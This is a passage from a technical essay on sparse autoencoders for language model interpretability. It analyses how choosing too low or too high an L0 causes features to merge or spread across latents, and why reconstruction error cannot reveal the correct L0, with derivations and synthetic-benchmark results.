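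| Latent $i$ fires; feature $j$ is absent | $\varepsilon^2 m_i^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 |
| Latent $i$ doesn't fire | none | 0 |

Only inputs of the type in the first row matter for a very small tilt. If $A$ denotes the event that an input is of this type, the slope of the expected error is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,E[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

In the worked example, the slope is $-2 \times 0.3 \times 1 = -0.6$. The slope is negative whenever $A$ can happen, so a slight tilt towards $f_j$ lowers the error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there. The proof assumes that strengths vary continuously, so there are no ties between latents and a very small tilt almost never changes which latents fire.

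If no input contains more than one feature, the event $A$ can't happen and the pressure to merge features disappears. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a matching result by a different argument. It proves that the correct dictionary minimises the loss in the limit where an input almost never contains more than one feature, provided the SAE has enough latents and the feature directions don't overlap positively.

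### A limit per input or an average

Both theorems limit the number of active latents on each input separately, as a TopK SAE does, whereas the true L0 is an average over inputs. That average can be below 1 even if the two features sometimes coincide, although Theorem F.1 treats it as greater than 1 whenever they do. If $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_{12}$ are all 0.1, the true L0 is 0.4, so an SAE that may fire one latent per input has a limit more than twice the true L0. Tilting the first latent still cuts the expected error from 0.10 to 0.038.

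Likewise, Theorem F.2 applies whenever some input has more than $K$ active features. Such inputs must exist when $K$ is below the true L0, but they also exist at many values of $K$ at or above it. In the five-feature data, many inputs contain more features than the true L0 of 2, so a TopK SAE without biases would be under pressure to merge features at $K = 2$, and the pressure would end only at $K = 5$. The theorems therefore prove that a per-input limit causes merging when it is too low for some inputs, but not that merging stops at the true L0.

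BatchTopK comes much closer to doing that, because it must drop features only when a whole batch contains more firings than the limit allows. At an L0 of 2, this happens only through chance variation between batches. For a batch of 500 inputs with independent features, the SAE would drop about 1% of firings on average, compared with 10% at an L0 of 1.8. The experiments with five features use BatchTopK, so they test the claim about the true L0 more fairly than the theorems do.

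### The five-feature experiments

In the first experiment on the five-feature data, $f_0$ has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four features, which are uncorrelated with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE at the true L0 of 2 and another at 1.8, using 15 million samples. They started the SAE with an L0 of 1.8 from the correct dictionary, so that if it ended up wrong, the cause couldn't be that training got stuck in a poor solution before reaching the correct one.

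The SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The SAE with an L0 of 1.8 moved away from the correct dictionary, as Theorem F.2 predicts. Its latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each gained a positive amount of $f_0$ but none of each other's features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reversed the correlation to −0.4, the SAE with the true L0 of 2 again learned the features perfectly. In the SAE with an L0 of 1.8, the same four latents each gained a negative amount of $f_0$ and again none of each other's features.

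Negative merging could affect very many latents in a language model, because most concepts are unrelated and rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry whose direction contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", which nobody would have reason to suspect from looking at examples of French poetry.

They then kept L0 at 1.8 and varied the correlation between $f_0$ and each of $f_1$ to $f_4$ from −0.5 to 0.5, the strongest negative and positive correlations possible when $f_1$ to $f_4$ are uncorrelated with each other. They measured merging as the average cosine similarity between $f_0$ and the latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$. This similarity rose steadily with the correlation, from clearly negative to clearly positive, and was zero when the correlation was zero.

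Another set of runs fixed the correlation at 0.4 or −0.4 and varied L0 from 1.7 to 2.0. Merging increased as L0 fell further below 2, and the components of other features mixed into each latent had the same sign as the correlation. Below 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the true features, so the measure of merging was no longer meaningful.

The pattern also appeared when the features were not quite orthogonal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the five directions small positive and negative overlaps and subtracted these from the measured similarities. They had to use an L0 of 1.9, because 1.8 damaged the SAE too much once the features overlapped. The results were noisier, but the latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ again contained some $f_0$, with the same sign as the correlation.

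### Where the theorem and the experiments disagree

Theorem F.2 correctly predicts that training moves away from the correct dictionary, but it gets the direction wrong in several of these runs. Strengths are positive, so $E[m_i m_j \mid A]$ is positive and the slope always favours a positive tilt. The theorem therefore predicts positive merging between any two features that are sometimes active together. Uncorrelated features are sometimes active together, yet the trained SAEs didn't merge $f_0$ with the others in the run with zero correlation, or $f_1$ to $f_4$ with each other in any run. With a correlation of −0.4, $f_0$ and $f_1$ are still active together on some inputs, but the merging was negative. The calculation in the worked example also favours a positive tilt, even though its two features have a correlation of −0.25.

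In Remark F.3 on the theorem, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that features only need to co-occur to merge, and that their correlation determines the size and sign of $E[m_i m_j \mid A]$, so anti-correlated features give a negative tilt. The negative tilt doesn't follow from their equation. Event $A$ includes only inputs on which both features are present, so $m_i m_j$ is positive on all of them, as they note in their proof. Negative correlation can weaken the pressure by making $A$ rarer, but it can't reverse it.

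The likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out and the trained SAEs have. The calculation that follows is not in *Sparse but Wrong*. Start from the correct dictionary, and let $a_i$ be the activation of latent $i$, which is zero when the latent doesn't fire. Let $r_j$ be the part of feature $j$ that the SAE drops: it equals $m_j$ when the feature is present but its latent doesn't fire, and zero otherwise. The decoder bias adds a constant amount $b_j$ of $f_j$ to every reconstruction. Now add $\varepsilon f_j$ to the decoder column of latent $i$, and keep the encoder and the activations as they were. The expected squared error along $f_j$ is

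$$E\big[(r_j - b_j - \varepsilon a_i)^2\big]$$

and its slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is

$$-2\,E\big[a_i (r_j - b_j)\big]$$

If there is no bias, this is $-2E[a_i r_j]$. The product $a_i r_j$ is non-zero only on event $A$, so this is the slope in Theorem F.2. But training also adjusts the bias, and the error is lowest when $b_j$ equals the average of $r_j$. Substituting that value gives

$$-2\,\big(E[a_i r_j] - E[a_i]E[r_j]\big) = -2\,\text{Cov}(a_i, r_j)$$

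The bias supplies the average missing amount of $f_j$ on every input, so latent $i$ can help only where the missing amount differs from that average. If $f_j$ is missing more often than usual when latent $i$ fires, a positive tilt reduces the error. If it is missing less often, the bias adds too much, and a negative tilt removes the excess. If the missing amount is unrelated to whether latent $i$ fires, neither tilt reduces the error.

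In a BatchTopK SAE, the sign of this covariance follows the correlation between the features. Selecting the largest activations in a big batch is almost the same as applying one threshold to all of them, so the SAE drops a feature when its strength is below the threshold, whatever else is in the input. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be 1 when the features are present and 0 when they aren't. If strengths are independent of one another and of which features are present, then

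$$\text{Cov}(a_i, r_j) = k_i\, d_j\, \text{Cov}(z_i, z_j)$$

Here $k_i$ is the average strength that latent $i$ passes on per occurrence of its feature, and $d_j$ is the average strength that the SAE drops per occurrence of feature $j$. Both are positive when the SAE drops some but not all firings. The covariance therefore has the same sign as the correlation between the features, and is zero when that correlation is zero.

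For the five-feature data at an L0 of 1.8, the SAE drops about 10% of firings. If we treat every strength as roughly 1, $k_i$ is about 0.9 and $d_j$ about 0.1. The slopes for $f_0$ and any one of the other features are then:

| Correlation | Inputs with both features | Slope without a bias | Slope with the best bias | Merging in the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25.6% | −0.046 | −0.017 | positive |
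| 0 | 16% | −0.029 | 0 | none |
| −0.4 | 6.4% | −0.012 | +0.017 | negative |

A negative slope means that a positive tilt lowers the error. The slope with the bias has the right sign in all three cases, while the slope without it has the right sign in only one. The same calculation explains why $f_1$ to $f_4$, which are uncorrelated, never merged with one another. It also implies that any non-zero correlation produces some pressure to merge, though a weak one produces little.

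The calculation also fits the single-latent experiments on hedging by Chanin and colleagues, in which the SAE drops all of $f_2$ on every input. If the latent for $f_1$ has the value 1 whenever it fires, the tilt that minimises the error is $\text{Cov}(a_1, r_2)/\text{Var}(a_1)$, which reduces to the difference in probabilities that predicted merging in those experiments. The decoder bias there absorbed an independent feature, a step that Theorem F.2 omits.

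This is still an explanation after the fact. It describes the first step away from the correct dictionary, not where training ends, and it ignores changes to the encoder. Repeating the five-feature runs with the decoder bias fixed at zero would test it directly. If the explanation is right, merging should then be positive at every correlation in the table.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK SAEs, because the two differ only in whether they select latents per input or per batch. This difference could matter for negative merging. In a TopK SAE, a feature goes missing because stronger features on the same input use up the available latents, so $r_j$ tends to be non-zero just when other latents fire. In the worked example, latent 1 fires on 60% of inputs and the SAE drops $f_2$ on 30%, all within that 60%. The covariance is $0.3 - 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.12$.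 It is positive although the features are negatively correlated, so the first latent would tilt towards $f_2$ even with a bias. TopK SAEs might therefore show less negative merging than BatchTopK SAEs, and might merge some features that are independent.

### From a tilt to a lost latent

The best tilt also grows with the share of firings that the SAE drops. This fits how merging steadily increased as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 2.0 to 1.7. It doesn't explain why the latents became unrecognisable just below 1.7, since dropping a few more firings should change the tilt only a little.

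One possible reason is that an L0 of 1.6 is enough for the SAE to give up the latent for $f_0$ and estimate $f_0$ from the other four latents. Those four each fire on 40% of inputs, so they can still fire whenever their features are present. Suppose the features' strengths have a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.15, and the ordinary correlation between the features' presence is 0.4. With about $0.39 f_0$ in each of the four decoder columns and a suitable bias, the expected error is about 0.10. The correct dictionary has to drop the weakest 20% of firings at this L0, and its error is about 0.23 even with the best bias.

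The same solution works for negative correlations, with $-0.39 f_0$ in each column. The advantage is smaller if the correlations are weaker, but the example shows how having too few active latents can leave a feature with no latent of its own, rather than just mixing feature directions. The four remaining latents would still resemble their features in this solution, so it can't fully explain what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw below an L0 of 1.7.

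### Fifty features

With five features and one simple pattern of correlations, four latents gained parts of a single feature. Real concepts have many correlations, and the larger synthetic data set is closer to that. According to *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, this data set has 50 features, whose strengths have a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.15. Their correlations are random and roughly balanced between positive and negative, so every feature has some correlation with many others.

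Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents on these data. At the true L0 of 11, the SAE learned all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. This SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the ground-truth SAE at the same L0, so minimizing reconstruction error favored the mixed latents over the correct dictionary.

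According to Remark F.3, every latent is damaged because the pressure in Theorem F.2 acts on almost all pairs of features at once. The covariance also explains the damage. Nearly every pair of features in these data has some correlation, positive or negative, so nearly every latent is pushed to take up parts of many features with both signs. The SAE also has to leave out a much larger share of the firings than in the small experiment. With an L0 of 5 and a true L0 of 11, it has to leave out more than half, compared with a tenth when its L0 was 1.8 and the true L0 was 2.

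The covariance doesn't directly explain why frequent features are affected most. The reason may be that their latents use the most of the L0 limit. The most frequent feature fires about seven times as often as the rarest, so dropping its latent frees about seven times as much of the limit as dropping the rarest feature's latent. If other latents can supply an estimate of the most frequent feature, as in the example with $f_0$, the SAE gains most by merging that feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't test this explanation.

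The outcome was more extreme at an L0 of 1, where the companion post reports virtually no relation between the latents and the true features. An SAE that can fire only one latent on an average input, when 11 features are present, can do little except learn directions that approximate common sums of features. Raising L0 later does not fully fix the problem. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training an SAE at too low an L0 and then moved it to the correct value, it kept many of its wrong latents.

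*SynthSAEBench* offers some evidence at a larger scale. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations in the benchmark, the SAEs explained more of the variance in the data, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting the true features. We would expect this if SAEs merge correlated features to improve reconstruction. But it is weak evidence about L0 in particular, because the benchmark's standard SAEs have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, and hedging from narrow width could produce the same result at any L0.

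## Why too high an L0 spreads a feature over several latents

When L0 is too high, the correct dictionary still reconstructs every input perfectly, because the latents it doesn't need stay at zero. But many wrong dictionaries can use the spare active latents to do equally well, and training can settle on any of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call these degenerate solutions and show them in experiments. Their theorems cover only the case where L0 is too low, in which minimising the reconstruction error pushes the SAE away from the correct dictionary.

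### Two tilted latents

A small example, which is not in *Sparse but Wrong*, shows how this works. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors with a strength of 1. Suppose $f_1$ appears alone on 40% of inputs, $f_2$ alone on 40%, both on 10% and neither on 10%, so the true L0 is 1.0. The SAE has two latents. Now turn each decoder column 20 degrees outwards, away from the other:

$$l_1 = 0.94 f_1 - 0.34 f_2, \qquad l_2 = -0.34 f_1 + 0.94 f_2$$

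On an input with only $f_1$, the first latent brings in an unwanted negative amount of $f_2$, and the second latent can cancel it:

$$1.23\, l_1 + 0.45\, l_2 = f_1$$

| Input | Frequency | Activations, correct dictionary | Activations, tilted dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ only | 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 1.23 and 0.45 |
| $f_2$ only | 0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0.45 and 1.23 |
| Both | 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 1.67 and 1.67 |
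| Neither | 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average number active (L0) | | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Average sum of activations | | 1.00 | 1.67 |

An ordinary encoder with rows $1.23 f_1 + 0.45 f_2$ and $0.45 f_1 + 1.23 f_2$ and no biases can produce the last column. Both dictionaries then have zero error, so training a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 1.8 does not favor the correct one.

Any outward angle below 45 degrees works equally well, so there is a continuous range of perfect dictionaries. They stay perfect even if the strengths or frequencies change. An inward tilt doesn't work, because rebuilding $f_1$ alone would require a negative activation, which the SAE doesn't allow. A small tilt therefore always adds a negative amount of the other feature, whatever their correlation. In merging at low L0, by contrast, the sign follows the correlation.

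Limiting L0 to its true value rules out the tilted dictionaries and leaves only the correct one. Suppose that an SAE has one latent per feature and no biases, and that every feature sometimes appears alone. If the SAE reconstructs every input exactly, its decoder columns must be linearly independent, so each input has only one exact code. An input with several features then needs at least as many active latents as it has features, so no perfect dictionary has an L0 below the true one. A perfect dictionary can match the true L0 only if each feature activates a single latent when it appears alone, and that latent's decoder column must then point along the feature. The argument also requires the correct width, since an SAE with a spare latent can learn a latent for a combination of features and go below the true L0.

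### Breaking the tie with a penalty

With any positive L1 penalty, the correct dictionary has a lower loss than the tilted one, although their reconstruction errors are the same. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, which averages 1.67 in the tilted dictionary and 1 in the correct one. The sum is higher in the tilted dictionary because its two latents partly cancel each other.

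*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a similar tie in real language models. A few coordinates in these models take extremely large values, so most of the variation in the activation vectors (97% in GPT-2) lies along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel. Delisle and Tan show that a single isolated direction has infinitely many exact solutions of this kind.

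SAEs trained with $k = 64$ from different random starting points each spread the direction over a different set of latents. Across ten models, each SAE used between 38 and 106 latents to represent it. Almost none of these latents had a counterpart (a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in another SAE trained on the same data.

Among the 50 latents whose removal most harmed GPT-2's predictions, adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share with a counterpart in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.00 to 63.47, and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction hardly changed. So the SAEs trained without the penalty had converged to different solutions of nearly equal quality, much like the tilted dictionaries.

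This result only partly matches the example, because the penalty didn't gather the direction into one latent. The number of latents partly aligned with the direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, though most of these now recurred between runs. A penalty can make training reach the same solution each time without making that solution correct. The test shows that one very strong direction can be spread over several latents whenever the SAE can activate more than one, but it doesn't show that a $k$ of 64 was too high for GPT-2, because Delisle and Tan didn't vary $k$.

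### Synthetic data with too high an L0

One experiment used a small data set with 20 known, orthogonal features, about five of which are active on an average input. Features $f_1$ to $f_{19}$ all fire more often when $f_0$ does. A BatchTopK SAE with 20 latents learned every feature at an L0 of 5. At an L0 of 6 some latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong. The SAEs with an L0 of 6 and 8 didn't mix $f_0$ into the other latents in a regular way, but an SAE with an L0 of 4 did. This fits the tilted example, in which the errors don't depend on which features are correlated.

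In another run on the same data, L0 fell slowly from 10 to 2 during training. The latents for rare features were the most damaged while L0 was above 5, and the latents for frequent features were the most damaged once it was below 5. The tilted example suggests why rare features are affected most when L0 is too high. If only $l_1$ is tilted, the second latent must also fire on inputs that contain $f_1$ without $f_2$, which raises L0 from 1.0 to 1.4. The rarer $f_1$ is, the fewer extra firings the tilt requires, so the same amount of spare L0 allows more errors in the latents for rare features.

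In this data set, the SAE learned all 20 features when the training loss combined the reconstruction error at an L0 of 8 with the error at an L0 of 4 and gave the second a twentieth of the weight of the first. With equal weights, the SAE still merged $f_0$ into other latents. The high-L0 error creates little incentive to merge features, and a small amount of the low-L0 error favors sparse codes enough to rule out the tilted solutions.

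On their larger data set, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE at an L0 of 18. Some of its latents mixed features, but many were still correct, unlike at an L0 of 5. The 20-feature SAE at an L0 of 8 seems to have been affected more than the 50-feature SAE at 18, although both exceeded the true L0 by about 60%. Both results are based on descriptions of similarity plots rather than counts of correct latents, so it is hard to tell how large the difference is.

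*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies a different setting, a small network that compresses 32 features, each absent 95% of the time, into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of the features well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted how many of those 22 features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with a decoder column.

| $k$ | Features recovered | Reconstruction error |
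|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.0106 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.0017 |
| 9 | 23% | 0.0006 |
| 13 | 11% | 0.0003 |

The average input has 1.6 active features, and only about 2% of inputs have more than four, so $k = 4$ is enough for nearly all of them. Raising $k$ further kept reducing the error, but the SAE recovered fewer features. SAEs with an L1 penalty showed the same trend, with recovery falling from 77% at an L0 of 4.4 to 15% at an L0 of 14.7.

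The size of this effect is uncertain. Bal later retrained the SAEs with $k = 4$ and $k = 13$ using a fully reproducible procedure, and the $k = 13$ SAE recovered 18 of the 22 features (82%) at the same threshold, compared with 11% before. The SAEs also had several times more latents than the network had features, which may have contributed to the errors.

### Why the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs sticks

Nothing in the BatchTopK loss discourages an SAE from using all the L0 it is given, whereas the JumpReLU loss penalises active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature data with different penalty coefficients. L0 stayed near 11, the true value, over a wide range of coefficients instead of changing linearly with the coefficient.

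Their penalty adds the following amount for each input:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,|a_i|\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|_2\big)$$

The tanh function is zero for an inactive latent and rises quickly towards 1 as the activation grows, so the sum is close to a count of active latents. With $c = 4$, the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for language models, the average penalty in the tilted example is 1.00 for the correct dictionary and 1.76 for the tilted one. Both dictionaries have zero error, so extra active latents can't reduce it, and the correct dictionary has the lower loss even when the coefficient is small.

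Dropping a real feature lowers the SAE's loss only when the sparsity coefficient $\lambda_s$ is large. With the correct dictionary, leaving out a feature of strength $m$ adds $m^2$ to the squared error and saves at most $\lambda_s$. If the strengths have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, about 98% of them are above 0.7, and dropping one of those adds at least 0.49 to the error. When $\lambda_s$ is well below 0.49, the SAE should keep nearly all the features and no spare latents, which leaves L0 close to the true value.

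This explanation compares only a few dictionaries and assumes that training finds the better one. When the coefficient is very small, the pressure is weak, and training may end before the tilts disappear. The explanation does account for why the plateau is at the true L0. In language models too, JumpReLU SAEs degrade less than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

### Spare latents and noise

The synthetic data above contain no noise, so additional active latents cannot reduce the error of an SAE with the correct dictionary. Activations from a real model probably contain some variation that no small set of features explains. Additional active latents can then reduce the error by fitting that variation.

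*Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a related problem in sparse coding, the older field that SAEs draw on. It considers data of the form $y = Az + \epsilon$, where the columns of $A$ are the true directions, at most $k$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, and $\epsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The paper proves that a sufficiently wide dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the true one while lacking some of the true directions. The difference in error is of order $k\sigma^2$ and doesn't vanish as the signal gets stronger.

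The first step of the proof is to show that the true dictionary has a lower error when it can use $2k$ columns per input instead of $k$, because the additional columns fit the noise. The second step is to build a wider dictionary whose columns approximate every combination of two true columns, so that $k$ of its columns can approximate a combination of $2k$ true ones.

The theorem keeps the number of active columns at the correct value and makes the dictionary too wide, so a theorem about high L0 is still missing. Its first step does apply to high L0, because it shows that with noise, even the correct dictionary gains from extra active latents. But that step keeps the dictionary fixed, so it doesn't show that a different dictionary would beat the correct one when more latents can be active.

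The effect also depends strongly on the amount of noise. Chidambaram and colleagues tested data with 200 true directions in 100 dimensions, five of them active at a time, and noise about as large as the signal. When they trained on the ordinary reconstruction error, every dictionary wider than 200 columns ended further from the true directions than it started, including those that started with all of them. When they cut the noise variance by a factor of 100, even a dictionary with 1,000 columns recovered the true directions almost perfectly.

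Overlap between features can have the same effect as noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used *SynthSAEBench* to test Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before selecting the next. These SAEs lowered their reconstruction error by using the small overlaps between feature directions, without learning the features.

Noise should also narrow the plateau, the range of penalty coefficients over which the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE stays nearly constant. An extra latent that fits noise removes roughly $\sigma^2$ of squared error, or somewhat more if the SAE can pick the best of many latents. Once the penalty coefficient falls below that amount, using the extra latent lowers the total loss, and L0 should start to rise. There may be no plateau if many real features are about as weak as the noise.

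### Dense codes with almost no error

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an extreme case of SAEs reaching low error with the wrong directions. The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, with four to eight active on an average input. Some features fire only when a particular other feature does, and the share of such pairs varies. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, 20 for each of ten combinations of settings. Each has a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty and either 256 or 512 latents.

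All 200 autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all 256 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Even in the best group, only 3.6% of the features had a match on average. The share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the share of features active in it. No latent met the definition of a merger of two features. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase.

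Doubling the amount of training in one group raised the similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 more SAEs with ordinary small batches instead of the full data set at each step, and again none recovered all the features.

These SAEs had an extremely high L0. The reported densities imply that at least 75 latents were active on an average input, in a space of only 64 dimensions. With that many directions available, accurate reconstruction provides very little evidence about any one of them. However, the count includes every activation above $10^{-8}$, so some of these latents may contribute almost nothing.

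The study is weak evidence that high L0 caused the failure, because Plascencia didn't set L0, which resulted from training. The results also don't follow L0 closely. With 256 latents and half of the pairs nested, the best match to the true features came at a density of 0.45, while SAEs with densities around 0.3 matched them less well. Raising the penalty further made the codes slightly denser and the directions worse.

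The failure also seems to contradict the tilted example, where any L1 penalty favours the correct dictionary. One difference is that 256 directions in 64 dimensions have to overlap. Two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.125. If eight features with strengths between 1 and 2 are active, an encoder that uses the true directions typically gives each absent feature a false score of about 0.5. A single encoder layer can't reliably separate these scores from those of weak real features, so the correct dictionary with a sparse code would have a much larger error than the dense solutions. Plascencia's paper leaves the encoder's limits open as one possible explanation, though this estimate is not from the paper. If those limits are the cause, setting L0 to the true value would not by itself recover the features in such data.

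### Which error does more harm

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for four types of SAE, each at $k = 20$ and $k = 100$, on *SynthSAEBench*, whose true L0 is 34. Each score below is the cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent, averaged over all true features.

| SAE type | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
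| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

All four did better at almost three times the true L0 than at three fifths of it, which supports the view that too low an L0 is the worse error. But the comparison has no SAE at an L0 of 34, so we can't tell from it how much harm the high setting did.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the two errors by changing L0 during training. They trained two BatchTopK SAEs on the 50-feature data, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. They moved both L0s steadily to the true value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps, then held them there for another 5,000. The SAE that started too high learned the correct features, but the one that started too low still had many wrong latents at the end.

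The tilted example shows why lowering L0 can repair a dictionary. Suppose we reduce the limit of a BatchTopK SAE and leave the tilted latents as they are. The SAE first drops the smallest activations, which are the 0.45s that cancel the unwanted parts:

| L0 limit | Error, correct dictionary | Error, both latents tilted by 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.16 |

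Once the limit is below 1.8, a smaller tilt gives a smaller error, all the way down to zero tilt. Training can therefore move gradually to the correct dictionary, and can start before L0 reaches the true value.

The SAE has no such easy route to the correct dictionary when L0 is raised from 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it has settled in a local minimum, because the merged latents had a lower error than the correct ones while L0 was too low. This explains how the SAE reached that minimum, but not why it stays there once the limit is 11 and the correct dictionary has the lower error. It probably stays because some features no longer have their own latent. To restore one, the SAE would have to repurpose an existing latent while removing parts of the lost feature from many others, and the error might rise along the way.

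The experiment doesn't show that the damage is permanent. The SAE that started at an L0 of 2 spent 25,000 steps below the true L0 and only 5,000 at it, so longer training might have repaired more of its latents. Older work on sparse coding also found a danger in increasing the number of active components. *Dictionary learning* (2018) describes a method that starts with one and increases the number using estimates from the data. According to the paper, allowing more components makes it easier to find all those present in a signal, but makes the estimates of their directions less accurate. If the second effect dominates, the method finds fewer of the right components and then raises the number again.

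## Why reconstruction error cannot pick the right L0

Researchers usually judge SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, a plot they call the sparsity–reconstruction tradeoff. This plot doesn't reveal when the wrong L0 has given an SAE the wrong directions. Below the true L0, an SAE with the wrong directions even has lower reconstruction error than one with the right directions at the same L0.

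### The usual argument

Training minimises reconstruction error, so an SAE with a lower error does its job better. But raising L0 also lowers the error, so a fair comparison needs SAEs with the same L0, and the best of these is the one with the lowest error. A plot of error against L0 can't rank one L0 above another, because the SAE with the lower error also has more active latents to interpret. By this reasoning, any reasonably low L0 is acceptable.

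Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite papers by Cunningham, Gao, Rajamanoharan and their colleagues as examples of this practice. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) write in *SAEBench* that most earlier work measured progress with unsupervised metrics of unclear practical relevance.

The argument relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that changing L0 does not change the dictionary's directions, which is false because features merge at low L0. The second is that no incorrect dictionary has a lower reconstruction error than the correct one at the same L0.

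### The correct dictionary has the higher error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the second assumption on their data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. They limited the ground-truth SAE, whose encoder and decoder have the correct directions, to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88. The SAE they had trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, even though every one of its latents contains parts of other features.

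We can reproduce the figure of 4.88 approximately by hand. The feature directions are orthogonal and the ground-truth SAE has no biases, so each missing firing of strength $m$ adds $m^2$ to the error. With 11 active features and five active latents, six firings go missing on an average input. BatchTopK drops the weakest ones, whose average squared strength is about 0.80, so the error is about 4.8. The same estimate gives the rest of the ground-truth curve:

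| L0 limit | Missing firings | Their average squared strength | Error of the correct dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | – | 0 |

The comparison slightly favors the trained SAE, because its decoder bias can supply the average missing amount of each feature. I estimate that adding the best bias to the ground-truth SAE would lower its error at an L0 of 5 by about 0.6, to roughly 4.3. This is still far above 2.73, so most of the gap comes from the merged latents.

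The bias matters more at an L0 of 1. An SAE that had no active latents and returned the average activation vector for every input would have an error of about 8.5, lower than the ground-truth SAE's 9.6. The SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained at this L0 also had a lower error than the ground-truth SAE, although its latents were almost unrelated to the true features.

The two curves meet at an L0 of 11, where the ground-truth SAE no longer has to drop any firings except a few caused by chance differences between batches. No other dictionary can therefore have a noticeably lower error. Training also finds the correct dictionary at this L0. Above 11, many wrong dictionaries have the same error as the correct one. Judged by reconstruction error, a training method that always returned the correct dictionary would look worse than ordinary training at every L0 below 11 and no better above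 it.

On these data, a researcher could still find the true L0 from the plot, because it is the lowest L0 at which the error reaches zero. This works only because the data have no noise and the SAE has exactly one latent per feature. If the SAE had a spare latent that could represent a combination of features, the error could reach zero below the true L0. The error may never reach zero if the data are noisy or the SAE has too few latents.

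### Five types of SAE on a larger benchmark

A language model's features are unlikely to be orthogonal, and nobody knows how many latents an SAE would need to represent them. *SynthSAEBench* is a better test in both respects, because its 16,384 features overlap and its standard SAEs have only 4,096 latents. On average, the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

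The benchmark arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children that are more specific. A child fires only when its parent does, and children of the same parent never fire together. Firing probabilities range from 0.4 for the most common features to 0.0005 for the rarest. The features also have weak random correlations with each other.

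Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. They measured how much of the variance in the data each SAE explained, which is higher when the reconstruction error is lower, and used two scores for the quality of the latents:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs every latent with a different true feature so as to make the total similarity as high as possible. It is the average absolute cosine similarity of these pairs.
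- F1 tests whether latents fire at the right times. It combines precision, the share of a latent's firings on which its feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires.

The benchmark page by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gives exact scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. Each cell below lists the two scores in that order.

| SAE type | Variance explained | MCC | F1 |
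|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.827, 0.835 | 0.675, 0.693 | 0.444, 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.791, 0.795 | 0.743, 0.753 | 0.824, 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.789, 0.792 | 0.753, 0.757 | 0.818, 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.770, 0.779 | 0.746, 0.793 | 0.860, 0.879 |
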